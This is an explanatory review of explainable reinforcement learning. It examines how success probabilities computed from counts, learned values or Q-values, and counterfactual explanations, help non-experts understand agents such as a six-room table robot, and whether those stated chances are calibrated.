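# Do success probabilities and counterfactual explanations help non-experts understand reinforcement-learning agents?

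## What a reinforcement-learning agent does and what its users ask

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, through rewards. The agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually learns which actions bring the most reward over time. Such agents have beaten people at Go and Atari games, and others steer drones or sort objects in simulation. The agent learns a large collection of numbers that mean little to most of the people who might have to work with it. Explainable reinforcement learning tries to give people understandable reasons for what the agent does. Two of the proposed methods are meant for non-experts, people with little or no training in machine learning. Success probabilities give the agent's chance of reaching its goal, and counterfactual explanations show what would have made it act differently or end up somewhere else.

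### A robot, six rooms and a table

Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable robotic systems*, trained a simulated humanoid robot to cross a floor of six rooms and reach a table in the last one. Two mirror-image routes lead from the starting room to the last room, each through two other rooms. Each of these four rooms also has an exit off the floor, and a robot that takes it cannot come back.

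The room the robot stands in is its *state*. In each state it can take one of three *actions*: go through the left door, go through the right door, or stay put. The robot gets a *reward* of 1 for reaching the table, −1 for leaving by an exit, and 0 for anything else. An *episode* is one run from the starting room to the table or an exit. The robot's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and training improves that rule.

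Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by the *discount factor*, here 0.9. The *Q-value* of an action in a given state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect after taking that action. In symbols, it is the expected value of r₁ + 0.9 r₂ + 0.81 r₃ + …, where r₁ is the reward for the action itself and the later rewards come from following the policy. If the robot makes no mistakes, the door to the table has a Q-value of 1 in the room beside the table. The right door has a value of 0.9 one room earlier and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 in the starting room. Staying put in the starting room for one turn before setting off has a value of 0.729, and stepping through an exit has a value of −1.

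The robot starts without these values and has to estimate them. After each move, it adds the reward it received to 0.9 times the Q-value of its next action. It then moves its old estimate toward that sum by a fraction of the gap, 0.3 in this experiment. Suppose all estimates begin at zero and the robot takes the same successful route three times. The first run raises the value of the last door to 0.3. The second raises the value of the door before it to 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.081. The value of the first door stays at zero until the third run, when it rises to about 0.022. The reward for reaching the table affects estimates only one room further back with each run, which is why training took hundreds of episodes.

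After 300 episodes, all three actions in the starting room had Q-values above 0.6. The values stayed below the ideal 0.81 at least partly because the robot kept choosing with some randomness during training, so its estimates reflect occasionally taking a wrong door. In a later version of the task, the Q-values in the starting room were 0.744 for left and 0.621 for right, and the robot went left.

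### Why a Q-value tells an outsider so little

Someone who asks this robot why it went left could be told that left has a Q-value of 0.744. The answer is accurate but nearly useless, because the number is in units of reward, which exist only inside the training set-up, and not in metres, seconds or chances. Cruz and colleagues start from the point that Q-values are meaningful in terms of the reward function, but not necessarily in terms of the problem the user cares about.

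Even a user who accepted reward as the unit could not work back from a Q-value to the gain, risk and delay it combines. A robot that is certain to reach the table on its third move has a Q-value of 0.81, but so does a robot whose next move has a 90.5% chance of leading to the table and a 9.5% chance of leading off the floor, since 0.905 − 0.095 = 0.81.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, give a simpler example that involves no risk. A drone can fly up, towards a treasure chest worth 4 points, or down, past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down. These values show that down is slightly better, but not why. Both routes yield 4 points, and their Q-values differ only because the coins arrive one after another, at discounted values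 of 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.81, while the chest arrives all at once at the end. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, attribute this problem to the value function, which compresses the rewards of many possible futures into one number. That number is convenient for choosing an action, but it doesn't show when anything is expected to happen.

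Both groups respond by splitting the Q-value back into the reward expected at each future step. *TalkToAgent* (2025), a system that uses large language models to explain agents, splits it both by time and by the objectives that make up the reward. These breakdowns show when rewards are expected, but readers still have to think in terms of rewards.

The size of the number also depends partly on an arbitrary choice of reward scale. If the designers of the table robot had set the rewards at 100 for the table and −100 for an exit, the value 0.81 would have been 81, and the ideal robot would have walked the same way. *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* (2023) shows that multiplying all rewards by a positive constant multiplies the Q-values by that constant. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) points out that such scaling does not change which policies are best in any environment.

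A subtler choice is reward shaping, which adds extra rewards along the way so that an agent learns faster. In the classical method, the designer gives each state a fixed score, called a potential, and the extra reward for a move is the discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, restates the guarantee that this leaves the best policies unchanged. It does change the Q-values, however. If the starting room has a potential of 0.5 and the places where an episode ends have a potential of zero, every Q-value in that room drops by 0.5. The right door goes from 0.81 to 0.31 and staying put from 0.729 to 0.229, so the right door is still better by the same amount. A user might take 0.31 to mean that the robot is likely to fail, when in fact it never does.

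Published agents differ as much as these invented ones. In *Introspection-based Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Episodic and Non-episodic Scenarios*, Schroeter, Cruz and Wermter (2022) trained a simulated drone to find a mailbox. The drone received a reward of 100 for success, a penalty of 100 for flying out of bounds or running out of time, and a penalty of 0.1 for every time step. It also gained 1 for moving closer to the mailbox and lost 1 for moving away. Some of its Q-values were negative, so the researchers had to rescale them before converting them to percentages. In *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Introspection in a Non-episodic Task*, Ayala, Cruz and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play the arcade game Space Invaders. They found average Q-values between 6.85 and 7.15 for all the agents' actions and called the figures meaningless as an explanation. Nobody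 could tell which of the three agents was doing well from 0.744, a negative number and 7.15.

### What users ask, and what "counterfactual" means

People who work with a robot may want to know what it is doing, why it is doing that, why it isn't doing something else, what would happen if things were different, and how to get a certain result. Cruz and colleagues pick "why?" and "why not?" as the most important of these questions for non-experts. "What if?" is harder to answer because the answer has to describe a situation that did not occur.

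The stated chance of success mainly answers the question "why?" The table robot's user would read something like, "I went right because that gives me an 89.7% chance of reaching the table." A formula calculates that percentage from the action's Q-value, 0.621. A counterfactual explanation for the same robot might read, "If the right-hand door had been locked, I would have gone left." This tells the user which feature of the situation the choice depended on, without giving a number.

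Researchers use the word "counterfactual" for at least three things. Cruz's group usually uses it to mean a *contrastive reply*, which answers "why did you not do that instead?" by comparing two actions. Their robot arm, which sorts objects by moving them from a central table to tables on either side, would justify grabbing an object first by giving a 59% chance of sorting everything, against 38% for moving left. Schroeter and colleagues give the same kind of reply for the drone, with 97% for left and 88% for right. The smaller percentage is hypothetical, since it describes an action the agent did not take. But the situation stays the same, so the user does not learn what would have to change for the drone to turn right. A *standalone explanation* answers "why did you do that?" and mentions only the chosen action.

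Other researchers use "counterfactual" to mean a *counterfactual state*, an altered situation in which the agent would have chosen a different action. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) define it as a state in which the agent's policy picks either any action other than its original one or a particular action that the user has named. In their example, an agent in a small grid world controls a soldier who protects a villager from skeletons. If the villager were three tiles closer, the soldier would have time to attack the nearest skeleton instead of hurrying north. The locked door in the example above is also a counterfactual state.

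A *counterfactual sequence* is a series of actions, different from those the agent took, that would have led to another outcome. Ruggeri and colleagues describe a 2018 method by van der Waa and others that comes close to this. It compares the most likely course of events under the agent's policy with the most likely course under a policy that a person would have expected. Ruggeri and colleagues criticize this approach because the most likely course may leave out much of what could happen when chance plays a part, and because the method needs a complete model of the environment, which many agents never have.

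A study may find that people like "counterfactual explanations" when its participants saw only two percentages side by side. That finding isn't evidence about explanations that involve locked doors or alternative routes.

### Opinions, performance and four kinds of understanding

Researchers test explanations on people by collecting *ratings*, which are participants' opinions of an explanation, or *performance measures*, which show how much participants get right with its help. In the survey reported in *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (Cruz, Young and colleagues, 2022), participants watched a robot act, read a one-sentence explanation, and rated its usefulness from 0 (not at all useful) to 10 (extremely useful). The survey did not measure performance. The paper acknowledges a related limitation, which is that participants never performed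 the tasks themselves, so usefulness may not have been their main concern.

Gyevnar and Towers argue that the field relies too heavily on ratings, which record opinions and may vary with the wording of the question or with who answers. They want researchers to measure whether an explanation changes what people do. They would still collect ratings, partly because opinions may affect whether people adopt a system and partly because a mismatch between ratings and behavior is informative. Someone with strong but wrong beliefs about an agent may be worse off than someone who received no explanation. Gyevnar and Towers also recommend that every study include a condition with no explanation, as a baseline to show whether participants' performance is close to guessing or biased.

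What should people get right, though? "Understanding an agent" could mean several abilities, and a person can have one without the others.

The easiest ability to test is predicting the agent's next action. A participant sees a state and an explanation and picks what the agent will do. Scoring is simple, but guessing correctly can be easy when there are few actions, and in a task of a thousand steps one correct prediction is weak evidence that the participant understands the agent's plan. The explanation also must not reveal the action, which rules out explanations such as "I went right because..."

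To test whether participants can identify an agent's goal, Gyevnar and Towers suggest training several agents on separate reward functions, so that one soldier protects the villager, another only kills skeletons and a third tries to die as soon as possible. Participants then choose the right goal from a list. This test takes more preparation, and again some explanations reveal the answer, such as one that gives the chance "of reaching the table" and so includes the goal.

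Engineers need to spot faults before they release an agent and after something has gone wrong. One could show a tester two table robots, one of them trained by mistake to value the exits, and ask which is defective. Ordinary users have more need to know when to rely on the agent, which means knowing when to let the robot carry on and when to step in. A team's score on a shared task can measure this, but a team may do well without any explanation. Gyevnar and Towers doubt that one explanation can suit everybody, since an explanation that helps a researcher find a bug may not help an end user judge how far to trust the system.

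A success percentage seems best suited to helping users decide whether to rely on the robot. It seems weak as a guide to what the robot will do in a room the user has not seen, because it contains no description of the room. In 2021 nobody had established even the first of these points. The Space Invaders agents of Ayala and colleagues had all learned to destroy the alien fleet, and the researchers could turn their Q-values into percentages, but the percentages for the six possible actions ran only from 67.8% to 68.8%. An explanation such as "I fired because that has a 68.8% chance, against 67.8% for moving left" gives users little reason for the choice. The researchers guessed that the percentages were so close because, in such a long game, almost any first move can begin a winning sequence.

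They ended their paper with the question that the later user studies address. They wrote that success probability might make an agent's behaviour easier to understand, but that it was unclear to what extent, and that a user study would have to show whether it is "a valid metric to use as a base for explainable reinforcement learning". They thought this question was most pressing in complex tasks, where a non-expert cannot easily see how an action serves the goal. "Valid" here covers both the percentage's value to users and its accuracy. A user study can test whether people like the percentage or do better with it, but checking whether an agent that reports a 68% chance of success succeeds 68 times in 100 requires counting its successes.

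## How a chance of success is computed

Counting successes can produce a stated chance as well as test one. *Memory-Based Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Cruz, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2019) gave an agent in a small grid world a memory of its own moves, so it could report how often an action had led to the goal and how many moves away the goal was. The later paper on the table robot added two methods that need less memory. One learns the chance during training, and the other calculates it from the Q-value.

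### The case for stating a chance

An agent asked why it chose an action might say that the action "maximizes future collected reward" or that it follows "the optimal policy". Cruz and colleagues consider both answers unacceptable for a non-expert. Any well-trained agent could say the same about any of its actions, so the user learns nothing about this one. Most earlier research explained an action by pointing to something in the agent's surroundings, for instance by highlighting the part of a camera image that influenced the choice. That shows the user what the agent reacted to, but not how the action helps it reach its goal. A chance of success relates the action to the goal, and people already talk about chances with one another. Cruz and colleagues expect users who understand a robot's actions to trust it more.

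The lecture slides *Explainable Robotics Systems in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (Cruz, 2023) show the two kinds of number side by side for the 2019 agent. The agent stands in one square of a three-by-four grid and can move in four directions.

| Action | Q-value | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Down | −0.181 | 73.6% |
| Right | −0.411 | 65.6% |
| Up | −0.998 | 0% |
| Left | −0.998 | 0% |

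The agent goes down. A user who saw only this action's negative Q-value might take it as a bad sign, although the action had led to the goal about three times out of four. If the user asks why the agent didn't go left, it can reply that left has no chance of success and down has a 73.6% chance. Cruz's slides conclude that robots need to combine such answers with explanations based on features of the situation.

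The idea is older than 2019. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025; journal version October 2026) lists four works that explain an action by the probability of reaching a certain state or kind of state. Two come from Cruz's group, and the others date from 2009 and 2011. The 2011 system, by Dodson and others, advised students on which courses to take. Both early systems put their probabilities into ready-made sentences, as Cruz's group later did.

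### Counting past successes

The memory-based method keeps two counts for every state-action pair, meaning every combination of a state and an action taken in it. The first count, T_t, goes up by one each time the agent takes that action in that state. The agent also lists the pairs it passes through during an episode. If the episode ends at the goal, the agent goes through the list and adds one to the second count, T_s, for every entry. If the episode fails, T_s stays as it was. The chance of success is

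P = T_s / T_t.

Suppose the table robot has gone through the right-hand door of the starting room 80 times, 56 of them in runs that reached the table. The chance of success for that door is 56/80, or 70%. Another successful run through the door raises it to 57/81, or 70.4%, while a run that ends at an exit lowers it to 56/81, or 69.1%.

Every move in a successful run gets the same credit, even a move that contributed nothing. After 50 training episodes, the robot's chance of success from the starting room was about 48% for moving left, 70% for moving right and 64% for staying put. Staying put brings the robot no closer to the table, but it can still move right on its next turn. The percentage therefore reflects both the action and what the agent tends to do afterwards, including its poor early attempts, which stay in the count.

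An action's chance of success depends on the behaviour that follows it. *Long-Horizon Multi-Object Rearrangement via Distilled Tree Search over Continuous Actions* (2026) also estimates this chance as the share of the action's continuations that reach the goal, but a search procedure picks those continuations. The estimate therefore describes what the robot can achieve with the help of the search. The robot's unaided policy could have a different chance of success after the same action.

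The agent can also use this memory to answer other questions. The survey's example is the probability of reaching the goal within eight steps, which the agent can compute because it also records the number of moves to the goal.

Cruz and colleagues estimate that the memory needed is on the order of s × a × l × n, where s is the number of states, a the number of actions in each, l the average episode length and n the number of episodes. By this estimate, memory use would grow as long as the agent trains. But their published procedure seems to need much less, because it empties the list at the start of each episode and keeps only the two counts. For six rooms and three actions, it stores 36 numbers plus the list for the current episode.

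The method also needs states that recur, which is a harder problem. A robot that sees through a camera almost never receives exactly the same image twice, so nearly every pair would be visited only once, and its computed chance of success would be either 0% or 100%.

### Learning the chance alongside the Q-values

The learning-based method replaces the counts with one estimate per state-action pair, the *learned success value*. The agent updates it after every move, in much the same way as it updates the Q-value:

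new value = old value + α × (φ + next value − old value).

Here α is the learning rate, the fraction of the gap that the agent closes at each update. The next value is the success value of the action the agent takes next. The *success flag* φ replaces the reward and equals 1 when the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise. The update has no discount factor, so success counts in full however long it takes.

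For example, a door has a success value of 0.5, and the learning rate is 0.3. The robot goes through the door into a room where its next action has a value of 0.8. It has not reached the table yet, so the flag is 0, and the door's new value is 0.5 + 0.3 × (0 + 0.8 − 0.5) = 0.59. If the door had led straight to the table, the flag would have been 1, with no next action's value to add, and the door's value would have risen to 0.65. If the door had led off the floor, its value would have dropped to 0.35.

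This rule can produce a real probability because the flags from a whole episode add up to 1 if the agent succeeds and to 0 if it fails. The average of many ones and zeros is the proportion of ones, so the expected total is the chance of success. *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (2025) states formally that, in a robot's planning process, the value equals the probability of reaching the goal before failing, provided that both goal and failure end the run and that what happens next depends only on the current state. A related theorem in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) says that, when learning from final outcomes alone, passing the outcome back one step at a time leaves the target probability unchanged under ideal conditions. The 2025 system uses its success values to compare possible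 plans and the 2026 system uses them as rewards in training, so neither is meant to explain a robot to its users.

The learned values start at zero, and each successful run extends the changes back by only one room, as it does for the Q-values. After one successful run along a three-door route, the counting method gives 100% for every door the robot used, while the learned value is 0.3 for the last door and still zero for the other two.

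Storing the success values takes one extra number per state-action pair, or s × a in all. For the table robot that is 18 numbers, as many as it already stores for its Q-values. Because the Q-values guide the robot and the success values only explain it, the designers can choose rewards that speed up training, including shaping rewards that would make a Q-value hard to interpret. An agent that takes images as input would need a second neural network to learn the success values, alongside the one that learns the Q-values.

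### Converting a Q-value into a percentage

The introspection-based method stores nothing new. It starts from a simplified picture in which the agent receives a single reward, R, at the end of the task. Every move before that multiplies the reward by the discount factor γ, so an action that is n moves away from the reward has a Q-value of about

Q = R × γⁿ.

The agent knows Q, R and γ and can work backwards to the distance:

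n = log_γ(Q/R).

With a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, a Q-value of 0.621 gives a distance of about 4.5 moves, and the ideal Q-value of 0.81 gives 2. When Cruz and colleagues plotted this distance during training, it began at more than 50 moves and fell close to the minimum.

The next step turns the distance into a score between 0 and 1:

score = (1 − σ) × (n / (2 × log_γ 10) + 1).

The term σ stands for randomness in the environment and is zero if every action has its intended effect. For a discount factor of 0.9, log_γ 10 is about −21.9. The score therefore starts at 100% and loses about 2.3 percentage points for each move of distance. Substituting the expression for n removes both the distance and the discount factor from the formula:

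score = (1 − σ) × (0.5 × log₁₀(Q/R) + 1).

The method sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1. For the robot's Q-value of 0.621, the logarithm is −0.207, half of that is −0.103, and adding 1 gives 0.897, which is the 89.7% in the robot's answer. If one action in ten did not have its intended effect, σ would be 0.1 and the score would drop to 80.7%.

The estimated probability of success that Cruz and colleagues compute from a Q-value depends partly on constants they chose. They used a base-10 logarithm because its curve resembled those of the other two methods, then halved it and added 1 to bring it into a plausible range. As a result, a Q-value equal to a tenth of the final reward always gives 50%, and one equal to a hundredth gives 0%.

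The method's advantage is that it needs no counts, second table or extra training, so its additional memory stays constant however large the task is. It works with any agent that calculates Q-values. Users can request a score at any point in training, but the scores settle only once the Q-values do.

### The six rooms and the sorting arm

Cruz and colleagues compared all three methods on the six-room task. They trained 20 simulated robots for 300 episodes and averaged the results. The robots chose actions using softmax, a rule that makes actions with higher Q-values more likely but never rules any action out. At the softmax setting used in the study, a robot with ideal Q-values would be only about 1.4 times as likely to go through the right-hand door of the starting room as to stay put. In the room beside the table, it would be about 3,000 times as likely to take the door to the table as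 the exit.

In the first version of the task, every action had its intended effect. In the second, an action worked as intended 90% of the time, and otherwise the robot could end up in any other place reachable from that room. The researchers treated the memory-based counts as the standard because they came directly from observed runs. For comparison, they also made a deliberately poor copy of the counts by adding random noise. They measured how closely this copy and the other two methods followed the original counts over training, and both methods correlated strongly with the counts.

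These robots could best explain their choices early in training. After 50 episodes without randomness, right was well ahead of left, and the robot could say that it went right because right had the highest probability of success. In the version with randomness, left was ahead by 69% to 51%. The researchers attributed this reversal to the route that the robots happened to explore first. By the end of training, the probabilities for all three actions had converged, which makes sense because the two routes are mirror images and pausing only adds time. A fully trained robot can still report a high probability for its choice, but that probability no longer distinguishes the choice from the alternatives.

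For the robot arm the researchers used only the introspection score. The arm receives colour images of its table, 64 by 64 pixels in size, and a neural network estimates Q-values for its four actions (grab, drop, move left and move right). It has to sort six objects onto two side tables. It receives a reward of 0.4 for each of the first five objects and 1 for the last, so the total for a perfect run is 3. Putting an object on the wrong table brings a penalty of 1 and ends the episode, and each move after the eighteenth brings a penalty of 0.01. The researchers trained ten agents, which began with 1,000 random actions to collect experience.

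The Q-value for grabbing an object at the start rose from about 0.25 to 0.45 over 300 episodes. With R set to 3, a Q-value of 0.45 gives a score of 0.5 × log₁₀(0.45/3) + 1 = 0.588, which matches the 59% in the arm's reply. The assumptions behind the formula fit the arm less well than the table robot, because the arm collects rewards along the way as well as at the end.

The researchers also rebuilt the six rooms for a real robot and tried the explanations on a user. The robot justified its move from the first room with either a Q-value of 0.744 or a 95.8% probability of reaching the table, although the formula converts 0.744 to 93.6%. They presented this as a proof of concept. The robots did not yet generate their explanations automatically, so the researchers built the sentences from the calculated percentages.

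### Tasks without an end and Q-values below zero

The introspection formula needs a final reward, which some tasks don't have. In Space Invaders, for example, the agent scores points for each ship it shoots down. Ayala and colleagues replaced the final reward with the largest reward the agent can get in a single step. They trained nine agents for 50 million steps each with Rainbow, an algorithm that combines several improvements to deep reinforcement learning.

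Ordinary ships in the game are worth 5 to 30 points, depending on their row, and an extra ship that appears at random is worth 200. With R set to 30, the agents' average Q-values of 6.85 to 7.15 become 67.9% to 68.9%, almost exactly the reported figures. With R set to 200, as the definition seems to require, the same Q-values would give about 27% to 28%. Users would then read that the agents were likely to fail, even though the agents would play just as well. The score also no longer reflects the distance to a final reward, because it compares all the points the agent expects with the value of one ship.

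Negative Q-values are another obstacle, because they have no logarithm that the formula could use. The 2019 grid-world agent, whose four Q-values were all negative, could not have used the introspection formula at all. Schroeter and colleagues met this problem with their drone, which searches for a mailbox in a square with sides of 40 metres. It knows its own position and its distance from the mailbox, but not the direction. For each position, the researchers took the lowest and highest Q-values they had observed for any action and stretched that range to run from just above zero to R:

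rescaled Q = (Q − lowest Q) × (R − b) / (highest Q − lowest Q) + b.

Adding the small constant b keeps the lowest value from being zero, but the printed formula leaves out this final "+ b". Suppose the Q-values at one position range from −20 to 60, R is 100 and b is 1. A Q-value of 60 becomes 100 and gets a score of 100%. A Q-value of 20, halfway up the range, becomes 50.5 and gets 85%. Even a Q-value of 0, only a quarter of the way up, gets 71%. Most of the range therefore turns into high percentages, regardless of how likely the drone is to succeed.

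The researchers trained five drones for 35,000 steps on each of two tasks. In the first, the episode ended when the drone found the mailbox or ran out of time. In the second, which was endless, a new mailbox appeared each time the drone found one, and R was the largest single-step reward, as in Space Invaders. The researchers expected a drone in a corner to give higher scores to moves away from the edges, because most possible mailbox positions lay in that direction. The scores followed this pattern. In the top-left corner of the endless task, the drone could report a 95% chance of success for moving right and 86% for moving forward.

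The researchers attributed the high percentages to the simplicity of the task. They also acknowledged a flaw in the rescaling. It can produce high chances of success even for a drone that has failed to learn, because the best Q-value observed at a position becomes R even if that value is poor.

### A racing car and a spaceship

Portugal, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of Explainable Goal-Driven Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous Simulated Environment*, tried to learn the chance of success from images. Their agent drives a simulated racing car around a randomly generated track and chooses among twelve combinations of steering, accelerating and braking. They added a second neural network, built like the one for the Q-values, to learn the chance of completing a lap.

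The researchers first trained the network with the success flag and no discounting, as in the original method, but its outputs went outside the range from 0 to 1. They then added a function that squeezes any number into that range, and the output stayed at 0.6. Finally, they kept the squeezing function but went back to the ordinary rewards and discount factor. The network then gave usable figures, but its training no longer had the two features that make a learned success value a probability, the success flag and the absence of discounting.

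They also rescaled the introspection scores to run from 0 to 1, because cutting them off at 1 hid part of the results. After 500 episodes, the average estimated chance of success across the twelve actions was 75% with the second network and 62% with the introspection method. An automated driver could therefore report either figure, depending on which method its designers chose.

The second network added slightly to memory use and left processor use about the same. Memory readings over 200 episodes totaled 51.66 gigabytes with it and 48.48 without it. The researchers suggested using the second network for simple tasks, where they thought it gave the better estimate, and the introspection score where computing power is limited.

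Muñoz, Portugal and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Agent's Decision-making in a Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Scenario*, returned to counting successes, and did so for each stage of a longer task. In this task, a spaceship on a 10-by-10 grid must get clear of four black holes, collect a shield and fly into a wormhole, which destroys any ship without the shield. They trained the agent on each stage separately, for 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000 episodes.

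Explanations can then refer to the spaceship's nearest aim. Next to the shield, for example, it moved down because this makes it certain to collect the shield. Among the black holes, going down gives it a 60% chance of escape, compared with 25% for going left. These differences are far larger than the one percentage point that separated the actions in Space Invaders, probably because each stage is short enough for one move to matter.

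Going down has only a 60% chance of success because it puts the ship between two black holes, and the agent moved largely at random during training. Its exploration rate was 0.7, which usually means that 70% of its moves were random. From that position, the ship is one square from safety and would escape every time if it always chose its best action.

Muñoz and colleagues averaged the three tables of chances to produce one for the whole mission. They noted that no action reached 100% in the combined table and explained that no single action guarantees a return home. But the average is not the chance of completing all three stages. If each stage had a 90% chance of success regardless of the others, the average would be 90%, but the ship would get home only about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

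## Whether the stated chances are real probabilities

A user who reads that a robot has an 89.7% chance of reaching the table will probably expect about nine such runs in ten to succeed. That expectation is justified if the estimates are *calibrated*, meaning that actions given a 70% chance succeed about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. None of the papers on the table robot, Space Invaders or the drone reports a test of calibration. Cruz and colleagues did check their methods against one another. For the introspection score, we can predict much of the result of a calibration test with simple arithmetic.

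### Agreement with the counts

Cruz and colleagues used the memory-based counts as the reference and compared the other two methods with them for the three actions in the starting room. They measured the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between two sets of estimates. Its square root gives a typical difference, so an error of 0.01 means that the estimates typically differ by 10 percentage points. Without randomness, the errors ranged from 0.0065 to 0.0095 for the introspection score and from 0.0110 to 0.0178 for the learned success value. The table converts all the errors to percentage points.

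| Typical gap from the counts | Left | Right | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introspection score, no randomness | 9.7 | 8.1 | 9.1 |
| Learned success value, no randomness | 10.8 | 10.5 | 13.3 |
| Counts with added noise, no randomness | 13.7 | 15.7 | 15.0 |
| Introspection score, with randomness | 7.6 | 8.2 | 6.7 |
| Learned success value, with randomness | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.7 |
| Counts with added noise, with randomness | 16.5 | 12.9 | 14.8 |

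The noise in the deliberately poor copy of the counts had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, which suggests that the researchers multiplied each count by a random factor, typically making it 20% too high or too low. The learned success value was only slightly more accurate than this copy, and it was slightly less accurate for moving right in the version with randomness, where its error was 0.0171 and the copy's was 0.0166.

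The stated chances correlated strongly with the counts, though less so with randomness. This is weak evidence that they are accurate, because correlation doesn't measure how close the two sets of figures are. A method that always gave exactly half the counted chance would have a perfect correlation. All the curves also rise as the robots learn, so almost any measure of progress would correlate with the counts.

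The introspection score's small errors are also partly due to choosing a logarithm that matched the other two curves, so they are weak evidence that the same formula would work for another task.

The three methods can also agree easily in the starting room, because its three actions end up about equally good. In an appendix, the researchers examine the next room on the left-hand route, in the version with randomness. Moving right from there brings the robot closer to the table, and that action's chance of success is 86.91% by the counts, 93.75% by the learned success value and 85.93% by the introspection score. Moving left takes the robot off the floor, and the corresponding figures are 4.76%, 14.60% and 22.67%. Depending on the method, a robot explaining why it did not go left could put the chance of success at about one in twenty or at more than one in five.

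The true chance of success after moving left cannot be above 10%, because the action works as intended nine times out of ten, and when it does, the run ends in failure. Both of the newer methods give estimates above that limit. The action's average Q-value was 0.1202, and reading it as a 12% chance would have been closer to the counts than either method's estimate.

That Q-value looks too high. An action that earns −1 nine times out of ten should have a Q-value of about −0.8 or lower, so the robots had probably tried the exit too rarely to learn how bad it was. The formula would also turn 0.1202 into 48.6%, not 22.67%. The difference probably arises because the researchers averaged the scores of 20 robots, some of which were zero, which gives a different result from applying the formula to their average Q-value.

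### Why the counts are a poor yardstick

Because the counts include the robot's early failures, they lag behind its current ability. Suppose a robot reaches the table in 20 of its first 100 runs and in 190 of the next 200. Its success rate by count is 210 out of 300, or 70%, although its recent runs succeed 95% of the time. A method that correctly gave 95% would differ from the count-based rate by 25 points. Its squared error would be 0.0625, more than six times the largest error of the introspection score.

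The size of the gap between an estimate and the counts therefore doesn't show whether the estimate is accurate. To test calibration, the researchers would have had to stop training the robot and count its successes in new runs with the same policy.

### What the learned success value measures

Once the learned success value has settled, it estimates the chance that the robot will reach the table if the robot takes a given action and then follows its training policy. That policy includes random choices the robot makes to explore. If the designers switch exploration off before handing the robot to its users, its stated chances will still describe how it behaved with exploration on.

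Early failures soon stop having much effect on the learned value, but they remain in the counts. With a learning rate of 0.3, the last ten updates carry about 97% of the weight in the learned value. In the version with randomness, the learned values ended slightly above the estimates from the counts. A simple explanation is that the counts still included failures that no longer had much effect on the learned values. Cruz and colleagues instead attributed the gap to the missing discount factor, which they thought made the robot more far-sighted, but the success values don't guide the robot's actions.

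Such a short memory makes the values unstable, however. If a door leads straight to the table 90% of the time and straight off the floor otherwise, the value that a single robot learns for it would typically be about 13 points away from 90%, even after long training. This is because each new success or failure moves the value 30% of the way towards 100% or 0%. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training would reduce these swings.

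For the version without randomness, we can estimate where the figures should settle. With settled Q-values and the study's softmax setting, the robot would leave by an exit in about one run in a thousand, so its true chance of success from the starting room would be about 99.9%. Its Q-value for going left or right would be about 0.72, because the robot sometimes stays put and each delay reduces the reward by a tenth. This would give an introspection score of about 93%. The learned success values in the study finished close to 90%, which suggests that 300 episodes were too few for them to settle.

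*Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* defines the chance of success relative to the policy that produced the runs, and its system keeps retraining its estimator of that chance on new runs as the robot improves. In unfamiliar conditions, real robots that trained with the updated estimator had success rates 15% to 20% higher than robots that trained with a fixed one. However, the system gives failed runs partial credit in training, which may help a robot learn but would tend to push the estimates above the true chance.

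### What the logarithm does to a known chance

The introspection score can be checked without a robot by applying its formula to a case where the true chance of success is known. An agent that is certain to succeed has a true chance of 100% at any distance from the goal. With a final reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, its score is 100% only when its next action completes the task, and each additional step lowers it by about 2.3 percentage points. The score is 90.8% when four steps remain after the next action, and 0% when 44 remain.

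As this agent approaches the goal, its introspection score rises from 90.8% to 93.1%, 95.4%, 97.7% and finally 100%. A real probability of success can't rise this predictably. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning* proves that, on average, the probability at the next step equals the probability now. Good or bad luck may change it, but any rise that could be foreseen would already be included in the current probability. The introspection score rises predictably because it measures nearness to the goal as well as risk.

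Distance to the goal does not affect the Q-value when the agent's next action either reaches the goal or ends the run in failure, so only the risk of failure remains. In that case, the Q-value equals the true chance of success if failure is worth 0, but equals twice that chance minus 1 if failure is worth −1, as it was for the table robot.

| True chance | Score if failure is worth 0 | Score if failure is worth −1 |
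|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50.0% | none (negative Q-value) |
| 25% | 69.9% | none (negative Q-value) |
| 50% | 84.9% | 0% |
| 75% | 93.8% | 84.9% |
| 90% | 97.7% | 95.2% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

A user who reads "50%" in the first row would expect the agent to succeed once in two attempts, but it would succeed once in ten. The score overstates the chance of success most, by 45 points, when the true chance is about 22%. Changing the penalty for failure can lower a score from 84.9% to 0% without changing the agent's chance of success.

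The correction for randomness can itself make the scores too low. Where actions go wrong 10% of the time, the formula multiplies every score by 0.9, so no score can be above 90%. But a robot beside the table succeeds more often than that, because some failed attempts leave it where it is and it can try again. The Q-values also already reflect the randomness, since the robot learned them in the same unreliable environment, so the formula deducts for it a second time.

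The robot arm's score of 59% for grabbing an object is hard to interpret for similar reasons. A flawless arm needs 18 actions to sort its six objects. If it collects a reward on every third action, discounting lowers its Q-value at the start to about 1.12. Dividing by the total reward of 3 and applying the formula gives a success probability of 78.5%, even though this arm never makes a mistake.

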